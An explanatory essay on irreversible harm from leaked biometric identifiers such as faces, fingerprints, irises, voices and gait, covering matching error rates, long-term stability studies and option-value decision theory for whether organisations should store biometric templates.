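# Managing irreversible harm when AI systems use faces, voices and other identifiers that cannot be revoked

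## What it means for an identifier to be impossible to revoke

An identifier is irrevocable if its bearer cannot replace it after exposure. A face is irrevocable, unlike a password. Biometric recognition, the automated recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour, relies on such identifiers, including faces, fingerprints, irises, voices, gait (the way a person walks) and typing speed. Banks, border agencies and phone makers use it routinely, partly because people always have these characteristics with them. A harm is irreversible if no later action can undo it. Whether the leak of an irrevocable identifier causes irreversible harm depends on exactly what leaked and what someone else can do with it.

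### One password and one fingerprint

A single breach can expose both revocable and irrevocable identifiers. NYC Health + Hospitals disclosed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had copied files from its systems between late November 2025 and mid-February 2026. Depending on the person, the files could include login details for online accounts, card numbers and Social Security numbers, as well as fingerprints and palm prints. The breach affected at least 1.8 million people, according to SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026). The 12 million in that title is the extortion group's own unconfirmed figure.

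The hospital system advises anyone whose login details may have leaked to change the password on that account and on any other account with the same or a similar one. This takes a few minutes and makes the stolen password useless. The advice includes no equivalent step for fingerprints. A victim whose fingerprint leaked can accept 24 months of free credit monitoring, put a fraud alert or a freeze on her credit file, and go to the police. These steps protect her credit, but her fingerprint will be the same when the monitoring ends. She could switch to another finger wherever the thief doesn't have that print too, but she has ten at most.

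She could also give up fingerprint login, one service at a time. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to government services online, require a service that accepts biometrics to always offer a non-biometric alternative. They also require providers to be able to invalidate a lost or stolen physical authenticator, such as a security key, as soon as its owner reports the loss. A provider can't invalidate a finger. It can only stop accepting it, and other providers can still accept it.

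People can have recourse without replacing the identifier, though. The hospital system suggests a credit freeze to people whose Social Security numbers were exposed, and does not tell them to get new numbers. A freeze blocks one of the things a thief would use the number for. For a stolen fingerprint, the useful question is whether a similar protection exists.

### How a system decides that two recordings show one person

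*Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2022) breaks enrolment into small steps. A sensor captures the characteristic, and the system makes a sample from it, such as a photograph or a voice clip. Software then extracts the distinctive features, converts them into a set of numbers called a template, and stores it for later comparison. In modern face recognition, a neural network computes the template as a vector, often of 512 numbers, called an embedding. The network places embeddings of one person's photographs close together and those of different people far apart.

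When the person returns, the system takes a fresh sample, computes a fresh template and compares it with the stored one. A password check asks whether two strings are identical. That test would fail here almost every time, because light, pose and finger pressure differ from one recording to the next. The system computes a similarity score instead. For two embeddings x and y the usual choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

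s(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The operator chooses a threshold t, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. The threshold was 0.38 for one of the face networks trained in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (Bhatta, King and Bowyer, 2025). At that threshold, the system treats two photographs that score 0.45 as the same person and two that score 0.30 as different people, whoever is actually in them.

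So the system can go wrong in two ways. A false match occurs when two different people score at or above t, and a false non-match when two samples of one person score below it. The corresponding error rates are

FMR(t) = P(s ≥ t | different people)

FNMR(t) = P(s < t | same person)

Raising the match threshold t lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Operators usually prefer to keep false matches rare, since a genuine user who is turned away can try again. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The false match rate covers only impostors who present their own face or finger, not those who present a copy of the genuine user's.

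Everything so far describes verification, which checks a claimed identity with one comparison. *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (2026) defines identification as finding a person in a large database with no other identifier to go on. With a false match rate f and N enrolled people, a search for somebody who is not in the database produces on average N × f false matches. If f is 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 people are enrolled, the average is one, and the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, or about 63%, if the comparisons are independent. With a million people enrolled at the same rate, the average is 100. Searches of that size need a far stricter threshold, which will miss more true matches.

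Identification also needs no cooperation from the person, only a camera and a database, whereas verification requires the person to claim an identity. Bisztray and colleagues add classification, in which software sorts people by sex, age or apparent emotion without identifying them. They argue that EU data protection law protects people less against classification than against recognition.

### What can leak, and what anyone can replace

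Three separate things can get out: the sample, the template, and the link between a name and a body.

Nobody can take back a biometric sample once others have copies, and a new photograph of the same face does not make the old one less useful. Some behavioural identifiers can be replaced, though. *BlowLive* (2026) describes a login method based partly on the sound a person makes when blowing, and a user whose blowing pattern leaks can adopt a different one. Voices and gaits are also behavioural, but few people could change theirs on request.

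In principle, an operator can cancel a template and compute a different one from the same characteristic, provided that the system was built to allow this. NIST notes that the availability of such systems is limited. Writers often confuse the argument by using "biometric" for both the trait and the template computed from it. *BlowLive*, for instance, holds that fingerprint, iris and face templates cannot be revoked because the traits are permanent, but a permanent trait does not make its template permanent. However, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FaceLinkGen*, regenerated recognisable faces from templates that were designed to be safe, so a leaked template can also expose a biometric sample.

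The link between a person's name and body tends to get less attention. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, note that the international standard on protecting biometric data, ISO/IEC 24745, separates the identity reference (name, address and so on) from the biometric reference. Anyone who holds a record joining the two can use it to find a stranger's name from their face. Deleting the original record leaves any copies in place, and changing one's name helps little when the same face connects the old name to the new one.

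An identifier can also be falsely linked to a person. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *What Can Someone Do With Your Biometric Identifiers*, using another person's biometric is difficult, and the more likely fraud is a fake driving licence with the victim's details and the criminal's face. The issuer or bank can repair that kind of damage by cancelling the document or account and correcting its records, but nobody can take back a true link between a person and an identifier once it has been disclosed.

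### A characteristic that was never secret

Besides being impossible to change, a face makes a poor password because it is not secret. According to NIST, biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets". Anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on the objects they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris. Recognition systems also identify people from ordinary video by face and by gait with high accuracy, according to *MultiGait* (2026), a benchmark of sensors for recognising people. It is not always clear, though, how much a "gait" system relies on body shape instead of movement.

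A biometric login therefore has to get its security from something other than secrecy, such as a second factor or liveness detection, which checks that the sample comes from a living person who is present. NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, requires liveness detection for faces, and bars voice comparison.

Bhatta and colleagues regard the theft of enrolment photographs as the less pressing kind of breach because faces are public anyway. This is a good argument for people whose pictures are already online, but a weaker one for fingerprints and palm prints. A thief would otherwise have to collect those one at a time from objects such as glasses and door handles, whereas a stolen database can supply them in bulk with names attached.

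### Four different harms

Impersonation is the harm people usually have in mind, and there is a good argument that they overrate it. In *You Don't Need to Burn off Your Fingertips*, the security researcher Troy Hunt argues that a usable fingerprint is harder to obtain than a password, harder to turn into something that works and harder to get past the system that checks it, and that people with the skill to do this seldom want to get into an ordinary person's phone. His comparison holds up well for a phone stolen in a bar. It fits a central database less well, because an intruder who copies the files remotely skips the hardest step, getting physically close to the victim.

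NIST says an impostor with no copy of the enrolled person's characteristic should succeed at most once in 10,000 tries. For an impostor who presents an imitation, it recommends a success rate below 7% in testing. At those limits, an impostor is about 700 times more likely to get in with a good fake than without one, which is why the second factor matters so much. Revoking the template stops a thief from feeding the stolen numbers back into the system they came from. It does not stop someone from holding a fake finger or a photograph up to the sensor, since the genuine finger or face still has to work with the new template.

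Revocation does not address the harm of being tracked or unmasked. Barni and colleagues warn that others can capture some characteristics covertly and at a distance, and that when many services use the same characteristic, whoever holds the records can follow a person from one service to the next. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026) likewise lists linkage across databases separately from disclosure of the iris itself. To unmask somebody in a crowd, a stranger needs a photograph with a name on it and any working face recognition network. Cancelling a template in a bank's database does not affect the photograph or the network.

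A template can also reveal facts about its owner. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, trained a classifier to read gender from the face embeddings of one group of people and tested it on people it had not seen. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for women and men, was 95.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody had trained the underlying network to recognise gender. They also prove that if a template is enough to identify a person, it also determines that person's gender and ethnicity, because these are fixed for each person in their data. A system can hide them from an attacker who has no labelled template of that person, but only by giving up some recognition accuracy.

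There is less evidence that biometrics reveal health conditions. Barni and colleagues list these conditions among the things a biometric characteristic can potentially disclose, but give no measurements. An operator who revokes the template cannot undo what a thief has already inferred.

A face recognition system can wrongly match someone even if no one has stolen their data. This can happen whenever it searches a database and its network produces similar templates for two people. Because a face changes little from week to week, the error can recur for as long as the operator keeps the same network, threshold and database. Making a new template with the same network would hardly help, but human review or removal from the database would.

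### The Illinois finding

The best-known statement that a leaked biometric is beyond repair is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). In the act's opening findings, legislators contrast biometrics with Social Security numbers, which people can change. They reason that biometrics are unique to the individual and "therefore, once compromised, the individual has no recourse", is at heightened risk of identity theft, and is likely to withdraw from transactions that use biometrics. The law passed unanimously after an initiative led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois, according to the organization's *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* page.

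After hackers stole the fingerprint files of 5.6 million US government employees, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Stealing Fingerprints* (2015) that the theft was fundamentally different from the usual thefts of credentials such as card numbers.

The Illinois sentence makes several claims that need separate tests. The claim that a person cannot replace the trait is about bodies, and researchers can measure how long a face or a voice stays recognisable. "No recourse" is a much broader claim. Bhatta and colleagues call it a misunderstanding of the technology, arguing that operators can replace templates. As a claim about law, it seems at odds with an act that gives people the right to sue. The remark about withdrawal is a prediction about behaviour, for which the legislators cite no data.

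The findings also concern a particular setting, finger-scan payments at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. The danger there is impersonation, and cancelling a template, adding a second factor or paying another way can all help. "No recourse" comes closest to being literally true when a stranger identifies a passerby by their face, which the findings do not mention.

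## Long-term measurements of how stable faces, fingerprints, voices and gait are

Bodies change slightly over time, although the Illinois legislators treated them as fixed. Researchers can measure how much this matters by comparing recordings of the same people made years apart. In most such studies, the similarity score between two samples from one person falls as the time between them grows, while scores between strangers hardly change. A system keeps accepting the person until their scores fall below the match threshold. A trait can therefore change measurably and still be permanent for practical purposes, and traits differ mainly in how long they remain usable for recognition.

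### Fingerprints

Yoon and Jain (2015), in *Longitudinal Study of Fingerprint Recognition*, sampled the records of 15,597 people from an operational database. Each person had at least five sets of ten prints, taken over a span of five to 12 years. They fitted a multilevel model, which gives each person a separate trend line around a population average, so that differences between people aren't mistaken for ageing. Scores between prints of the same finger fell significantly with time, but accuracy at the thresholds operators use stayed stable for the full 12 years. The estimates became much less certain when either print was poor quality.

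In an earlier, less reassuring study, Arnold, Busch and Ihmor found in 2005 that false rejections in a German federal police database doubled over ten years. A doubling matters much more if the rate starts at several percent than if it starts at a fraction of a percent.

Newer fingerprint results mostly concern accuracy rather than ageing. In a NIST test relaunched in 2025 after a 13-year gap, software from the French company Idemia missed the correct match in about 3 in 10,000 searches against 1.6 million index-finger images, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*, a trade-press report. Any loss of accuracy with age would start from that low error rate. But 12 years is a small part of a life, and someone whose prints leak at 20 will want to know whether they will still match at 50.

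### Adult faces

In a 2015 paper, Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain applied similar statistics to 147,784 police mugshots of 18,007 repeat offenders. With the better of two commercial systems, the average person could still be verified after 16 years, the longest gap in the data, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Their later *Longitudinal Study of Automatic Face Recognition* (2018) put the limit for verifying 99% of people at only about six years. An operator has to plan for the people who age fastest, and a Michigan State Police manager accordingly recommended new photographs every four to five years, according to Biometric Update's *MSU researchers investigate how aging can affect facial recognition systems*.

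Mugshots are taken at irregular intervals and under varying conditions. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, avoided both problems by inviting the same volunteers back to a photo studio at a German university, in a project with the country's Federal Office for Information Security. They enrolled 492 adults, with an average age of about 31, and analysed 2,476 frontal images taken between June 2022 and February 2025. One of the two commercial programs they tested produced no false rejections in 41,600 comparisons between images of the same person. In about six million comparisons between images of different people, it made 24 false matches, all between identical twins.

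By the third year, the average similarity score had fallen by 0.0155 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 6% of the way from a perfect score to a realistic match threshold of 0.755. Even this overstates the ageing, because the starting value comes from comparing the enrolment picture with itself, and any second photograph would score lower. Camera position mattered far more, as photographing someone from 45 degrees below cut the average score to 0.89 and led to a false rejection 17% of the time, often because the software couldn't compute a template.

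The three open-source systems drifted faster than the commercial ones. Schulz and colleagues extend their trend line far beyond their data, which cover less than three years, and conclude that the decline is compatible with the EU's renewal rules for identity cards. The line also pools everyone's scores without modelling each person separately. In a discussion of irises in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) warns against this kind of simple regression because it ignores which scores belong to which person.

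Better software can also offset the effect of ageing on face matching. Grother compares two album-cover photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, at thresholds that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would pass. He also added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found it when searching with a photograph of him from 2021. These are anecdotes about two men, but they matter for leaks because a photograph that was too old to be useful in 2014 may be useful now.

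Ageing still causes errors in face searches. NIST (2019) attributed the remaining errors largely to long-run ageing, facial injury and poor images. Grother's 2026 list is almost the same, with children added. He gives no separate error rate for injury.

### The iris dispute

Advocates of iris recognition long assumed that one enrolment would last a lifetime. Baker, Flynn and colleagues first tested this systematically in *Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse*, using 6,797 images of 46 irises from 23 people over about four years. They found more false rejections at longer gaps between images. Samuel Fenker and Kevin Bowyer at Notre Dame studied 322 people in 2012. After three years, at a very strict threshold, the false non-match rate had risen by 153%, with a confidence interval from 85% to 307%.

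NIST reached the opposite conclusion in its 2013 IREX VI study, which used records of 7,876 people. Iris systems usually compare two iris codes by the share of bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. NIST found that this distance grew too slowly over time to have a significant effect on recognition failures. Bowyer and Estefan Ortiz objected that the data came from a border programme that kept only successful matches. If ageing had pushed some comparisons past the threshold for a match, those comparisons would be missing, and the remaining ones would look stable.

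*Does Iris Change Over Time?* re-tested Notre Dame's own images with a commercial matcher. It reproduced the small but statistically significant loss of accuracy and attributed most of it to blur, noise, eyelids covering the iris and pupil size. The cause matters for deciding whether the iris tissue itself ages, but an operator whose users fail more often after three years has the same problem either way. Better cameras could fix some of it. For someone whose iris image has leaked, figures from both sides of the dispute imply that it will usually still match years later.

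### Voices

Voices change more. Finnian Kelly, Andrzej Drygajlo and Naomi Harte (2013) collected recordings of 18 speakers, covering 30 to 60 years for each, and found that the scores for matching speakers to their own earlier recordings fell progressively over time. A match threshold set at enrolment worked poorly decades later. The study was small, and the system it used is now obsolete.

In *Cross-Age Speaker Verification*, Qin and colleagues (2022) tested a modern neural network on a large collection of online celebrity videos. The equal error rate, at which false matches and false non-matches are equally common, was 1.9% on a standard difficult test and 10.4% when the two recordings of a speaker were at least 20 years apart. The gaps are approximate because software estimated the speakers' ages from their faces in the videos. This fivefold rise is much larger than anything in the adult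 fingerprint data, but a voice clip recorded 20 years earlier would still match its speaker most of the time.

### Gait, body movement and Wi-Fi

For gait, clothing has been a bigger problem than time. Darko Matovski, Mark Nixon and colleagues (2012) recorded a small group of volunteers over nine months while controlling what they wore, and identified 95% of them correctly. When clothing changed, accuracy fell drastically, regardless of how much time had passed between recordings. Nine months is too short to show how ageing, a bad knee or a hip replacement affects gait recognition.

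Accuracy also drops outside the laboratory. In *OpenGait* (2023), Chao Fan and colleagues tested one network on several datasets. On a laboratory dataset, its top match was the right person 97.6% of the time for normal walking, 94.0% when people carried a bag and 77.4% when they wore a coat. On video of 4,000 people in a supermarket, the figure was 64.6%. By 2024 the best systems exceeded 85% on GREW, a dataset of more than 26,000 people filmed by public cameras.

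Virtual-reality headsets record movement far more precisely than a street camera because they have to track the head and both hands. Vivek Nair and colleagues (2023) used recordings of 55,541 players of *Beat Saber*, a game about slicing blocks in time to music. After training on five minutes of movement per player, their model picked the right player from the whole group in 94% of cases using 100 seconds of new movement, and in 73% using 10 seconds. All the players were doing the same energetic task, which makes them easier to tell apart. The study did not test the effects of ageing, so it doesn't show whether a player would still be recognisable after ten years.

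People can also be identified without a camera or headset, by how their bodies disturb radio waves. Phones and laptops regularly send routers unencrypted reports on the state of the channel, which the routers use to aim their signals. In *BFId*, Julian Todt, Felix Morsbach and Thorsten Strufe (2025) showed that anyone in range can collect these reports and use them to recognise people walking past, including people who carry no device. They identified 197 participants with close to 100% accuracy. *WhoFi* (2025), which uses more detailed signal measurements, reached 95.5% on a dataset of 14 people. An attacker first needs labelled recordings of each target to train a model, and it is unclear how well that model would work after a change of room, furniture or season. There is almost no evidence so far on whether the way a person disturbs the signal stays stable over time.

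### Children

Children's faces are the clearest exception to the idea that biometrics are permanent. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (Deb, Nain and Jain, 2017) studied 919 children and estimated that 99% of them would stay above the match threshold, set at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, for two to two and a half years, depending on the software. The comparable figure for adults in the mugshot study was about six years.

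In *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition*, Singh and Schuckers photographed 330 children aged 3 to 18 every six months for up to eight years. They used one open-source face recognition network, with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Years between photographs | Genuine comparisons accepted | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 98.5% | 323 |
| Up to 4 | 95.7% | 199 |
| Up to 6 | 87.2% | 146 |
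| Up to 8 | 71.3% | 126 |

Recognition worked worst for the youngest children. At the stricter limit of 1 false match in 10,000, which NIST requires for logins, the acceptance rate across all time gaps was 82.3%, down from 95.5% at the looser limit. Singh and Schuckers acknowledge that the ages and lighting in their data were uneven, and a network designed for children might do better.

Face recognition also has difficulty with the teenage years. Grother reports a test of a Clearview AI algorithm on 3.8 million searches of a gallery of 1.6 million travellers. Among people enrolled as young teenagers, the algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years later. It was most accurate for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Some other algorithms did much better. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, Grother, Ngan and Watson write that face recognition often fails between the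 ages of 12 and 22, but rarely between 22 and 32.

Fingerprints are more stable than faces in childhood, but those taken in the first days of life match less reliably. *Biometric recognition of newborns and young children for vaccinations and health care* reports that a single finger enrolled in the first three days of life failed to match 23% of the time 15 to 30 days later. For babies enrolled after the first three days, the failure rate was 4%, and combining four fingers cut it to 0.63%. Jain, in a comparison of traits for identifying children, rates ageing as significant for faces and minor for fingerprints and irises, though he notes that the iris is difficult to capture when a child is sleeping or crying.

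### Why a thief's timescale is different

All of these studies measure whether a system still recognises someone who wants to be recognised, so they count each rejection as a failure. But a person whose data has leaked benefits from a rejection. A system that could match only 71% of children to photographs taken eight years earlier would be useless for logins, because it would turn away 29% of its users, but it would be very useful to someone who had stolen the photographs.

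The ageing curves partly apply to misuse too, because if a bank can match a woman's face to a ten-year-old photograph, so can anyone else who has the photograph and similar software. But an old photograph can remain useful for identifying someone for longer than the curves suggest. A person searching for a name doesn't need to set a strict threshold, and can look through the software's list of best candidates instead. They can also wait for better software, or bridge a long gap with pictures from the years between, matching a child of six to a child of eight and so on up to an adult.

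Other factors shorten the time that a stolen copy of a fingerprint or face stays useful. The copy has to get past liveness detection, which none of these studies test, and the stolen sample may be of lower quality than a studio photograph. The studies therefore give no single figure for this time, and a risk assessment has to estimate it separately.

Access matters as much as permanence. Grother rates faces as easy to steal, and fingerprints and irises as difficult.

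| Trait | Stability | Capture without consent | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Adults: about six years to well over a decade, depending on the software. Children: often only a few years | Easy, in public or online | Hard, since some software can see past sunglasses |
| Fingerprint | Accuracy steady for at least 12 years with good prints; poor in the first days of life | Difficult one person at a time, easy from a stolen database | Gloves |
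| Iris | Small loss over several years, cause disputed | Difficult; needs a close, sharp image, and near-infrared light for brown eyes | Closed eyes or dark glasses |
| Voice | Error rate about five times higher after 20 years | Easy, from calls and online video | Silence, or software that alters the voice |
| Gait | Steady over nine months in the same clothes; little evidence beyond that | Easy, from a distant camera | Partial, with a coat |
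| Head and hand motion | Little evidence over years | Easy for any service that receives the headset's data | Partial, by distorting the data before sending it |
| Wi-Fi disturbance | Little evidence over time or between rooms | Easy within radio range | Hard; leaving one's phone at home doesn't help |

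## The decision theory of harms that cannot be undone

An organisation that wants to store face templates must decide without knowing how long a stolen face or voice will stay useful to a thief, and it can't recall the copies if the templates leak. Economists worked out how to handle this kind of choice in the 1970s, while debating whether to develop wild land. Their main result is that when a step is irreversible and better information may arrive later, a positive expected value is not enough to justify taking the step now.

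### Forests

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the argument in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells Arrow and Fisher's example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). The authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, but they don't yet know how much people will value the standing forest. They may find out if they wait, but if they log the forest first, the answer will come too late to use.

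Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument as a two-period model. A planner chooses how much of a tract to develop in each period, and land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The planner knows the benefits for the first period but not for the second. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the choice reduces to developing all of the tract or none of it. Fisher and Hanemann then compare a planner who will learn the true benefits before the second period with one who won't.

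Developing at once is worth the same to both planners, since neither has anything left to decide afterwards. Holding back is worth at least as much to the planner who will learn, and usually more. She can pick the better use of the land once she knows the facts, while the other planner has to pick whichever use is better on average. In symbols:

E[max(develop, preserve)] ≥ max(E[develop], E[preserve])

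The prospect of learning more can only strengthen the case for holding back. Even a risk-neutral planner will develop too readily if they ignore that prospect and replace each uncertain future benefit with its average.

### Storing face templates now or later

Suppose a company can store its customers' face templates for two periods, and that storing them brings in 10 a period, in arbitrary units. There is a 30% chance that in the second period it emerges that thieves have misused stored templates, at a cost of 60 to the company and its customers together. Storing now is worth

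0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (20 − 60) = 2

This is more than the zero the company would get by never storing anything, so a now-or-never comparison favours going ahead.

If the company waits, it hears the news before it decides. It stores the templates in the second period if the news is good, and stays out if the news is bad:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting costs the company 10 in the first period but avoids a 30% chance of losing 50 in the second (the 60 minus that period's income). Avoiding that risk is worth 15 on average, so waiting leaves the company 5 better off.

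If the probability of misuse is p, storing now is worth 20 − 60p and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p). Storing now is better than never storing when p is below one in three, but waiting is better than storing now when p is above one in five. The now-or-never comparison therefore gives the wrong answer when p is between one in five and one in three.

Now suppose that the company can cancel the templates and issue new ones for 5, and that this repairs all the damage. Storing now is then worth

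0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (20 − 5) = 18.5

The best the company could do without this ability was 7, so it should be willing to pay up to 11.5 for a system with revocable templates. It is generous to assume that new templates repair everything, because they do nothing about stolen photographs.

### Two ways to measure the value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of holding back when more information may still arrive. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea, option value, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a closely related idea from finance in their 1994 textbook on investment. A firm that could build a factory is like someone who holds a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's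 value as part of the cost.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two values were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that they are not, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out exactly how they differ. He compares the value, V, of up to four courses of action: acting now, waiting when new information is expected, waiting when none is expected but acting later is still possible, and never acting.

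Quasi-option value = V(wait, news) − V(wait, no news)

Dixit-Pindyck value = max[V(now), V(wait, news)] − max[V(now), V(never)]

Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the company has already decided to wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the company's overall gain from being allowed to wait and learn, compared with a now-or-never choice. Traeger adds the simple option value, V(wait, no news) − V(never), which is the value of being free to act later even if no new information arrives.

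In the example, a company that waits and learns nothing would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 60) = −8 from storing in the second period, so it would not store and would get 0. The quasi-option value is 7 − 0 = 7, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 7 − 2 = 5. The table adds two variations, one with a lower risk and one with revocable templates.

| | Irrevocable, 30% risk | Irrevocable, 10% risk | Revocable for 5, 30% risk |
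|---|---|---|---|
| Store now | 2 | 14 | 18.5 |
| Wait, with news | 7 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Wait, without news | 0 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Quasi-option value | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Simple option value | 0 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Dixit-Pindyck value | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Better choice | Wait | Store | Store |

Each measure has its own decision rule. Under the first, the company waits if the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive and otherwise applies the ordinary test. Under the second, it acts now only if the net value of doing so exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Traeger recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value for simply reaching a decision and the other two for seeing what is at stake. When the templates are revocable, both main measures are zero, because the company would store the templates even after bad news, so the news can't change its decision.

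The middle column illustrates a mistake that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out to correct in *Quasi-Option Value*. The economist Myrick Freeman had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative, but they argued that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. At a 10% risk, waiting is worse than storing now by 5, but the quasi-option value is still 5. It can never be negative, because a company that receives news is free to ignore it. It can be too small to justify waiting, and Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible steps are always wrong.

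Fisher and Hanemann also agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value corrects the error of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages and is not a separate benefit. An analyst writing a risk assessment who has already worked out that waiting is worth 7 would therefore count the same value twice by adding quasi-option value.

Few estimates exist of how large the correction is in practice, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis. A study of Costa Rican forests found that it mattered much less than ordinary problems of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of taking another year to learn more came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement on average. These studies are about land and water, and their results differ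 so widely that they give little idea of how large the correction is likely to be for biometric data.

### If waiting teaches nothing

The figure of 7 depends on news reaching a company that has stored nothing. If the company can only learn by storing templates, waiting is worth 0 and storing now, at 2, is better. But it has a third choice. Suppose it enrols a tenth of its customers, and this is enough to reveal the truth by the second period. If the news is good, it earns 1 and then 10. If the news is bad, it has a tenth of the loss it would otherwise have had:

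0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × (−4) = 6.5

A pilot covering a share s of customers is worth 7 − 5s, so the company should make it as small as it can while still learning something. But the people in the pilot bear the risk for everyone else, and if the results are bad, their faces stay exposed even after the company drops the idea.

In a 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that depends on development from learning that doesn't. An oil company finds out whether there is oil under the seabed by drilling exploratory wells. Biologists find out whether a wild plant has medicinal uses by studying it, which doesn't require clearing its habitat. Fisher and Hanemann suggest that development tends to reveal its own benefits, while separate research usually reveals the costs of losing what was there.

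Biometrics seem to follow this pattern fairly well. A company has to run a face login to learn whether its customers like it and how often it turns them away. But it can learn about the dangers from researchers' attacks on other systems and from other organisations' breaches. If every organisation waits for somebody else's breach, though, there will be less to learn from.

Stolen templates also leave few traces, so the company may never learn that they were misused. Suppose it hears about misuse only half the time that it happens. Hearing nothing then reassures the company so little that it would still expect to lose slightly by storing templates in the second period, and waiting is again worth 0. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting beats storing now only if the company would learn of misuse at least two times out of three. Harm that cannot be detected is just as bad, but it removes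 this reason to wait. The company is left with the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, in which the ability to revoke templates still matters a lot.

The company also may not bear the full cost of a leak. If it pays 20 of the 60 and its customers bear the rest, storing now is worth 14 to the company and waiting is worth 7, so it will store now, even though waiting is better for everyone taken together.

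In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how to regulate a firm that can scale a technology up but never down. In their model, the firm learns both by scaling up and by letting time pass, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It also cares less than society does about the harm if the technology turns out badly, or gains more if it turns out well. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself.

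This works because the firm is keener to expand than society would like. If it stays below the cap, it has good reason to be cautious, and its caution benefits everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. For face recognition, such a policy might limit how many people a system can enrol each year, with the limit rising as long as similar systems avoid misuse. The model treats a technology as simply good or bad, and does not specify where to set the cap or how to enforce it.

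In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) analyses the same three choices for a firm adopting AI. In his model, a pilot builds the firm's skills, and it beats waiting exactly when those skills are worth more than the pilot costs. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and piloting more attractive and leaves the value of full deployment unchanged. Deployment becomes more attractive if the system is modular, so that the firm can swap in later improvements, much as revocable templates favoured storing now. But the model includes only the firm's own profits and costs, not harm to the people whose data the firm holds.

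### Irreversible losses from waiting

In the example, a company that waits loses only one period's income, but other delays can do irreversible harm. If a clinic delays using fingerprints to track babies' vaccinations, a child could miss one and die. Waiting remains the better choice in the example as long as the extra harm it causes is below 5, the Dixit-Pindyck value.

Sunstein stresses that climate policy involves irreversible losses on both sides. Emissions do irreversible damage, but money spent on cutting them can't be recovered either, and a shift to nuclear power brings permanent risks of its own. Economists have used the same theory to argue both for acting sooner and for acting later. For biometric databases, the case for waiting is usually stronger. A bank that decides against storing faces this year can start next year, but it can't undo a leak. It also can't recover money sunk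 into cameras and gates, which is another reason to wait. When the biometric itself protects someone's life or safety, however, the answer depends on the size of the losses on each side.

The example also assumes that the company knows the risk is 30%, a number hardly anyone could defend in practice. If the risk could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, storing now is worth between 14 and −4, and waiting between 9 and 6. Compared with storing now, waiting is worth 5 less if the risk is 10% and 10 more if it is 40%. This favours waiting for a cautious company, but doesn't settle the matter. The OECD notes that waiting may also reveal the probabilities. If nothing can resolve the uncertainty, the company gains nothing by waiting.

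### Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique

Sunstein argues that a harm can be called irreversible in two senses. Economists mean a loss of flexibility, which option value measures. Environmentalists often mean the loss of something unique. If a species of tiger dies out, the loss is permanent, and no sum of money is the same sort of thing as a tiger. Tigers aren't infinitely valuable, and people trade such things off against money all the time, but Sunstein argues that listing the loss as one more cost leaves out what is distinctive about it.

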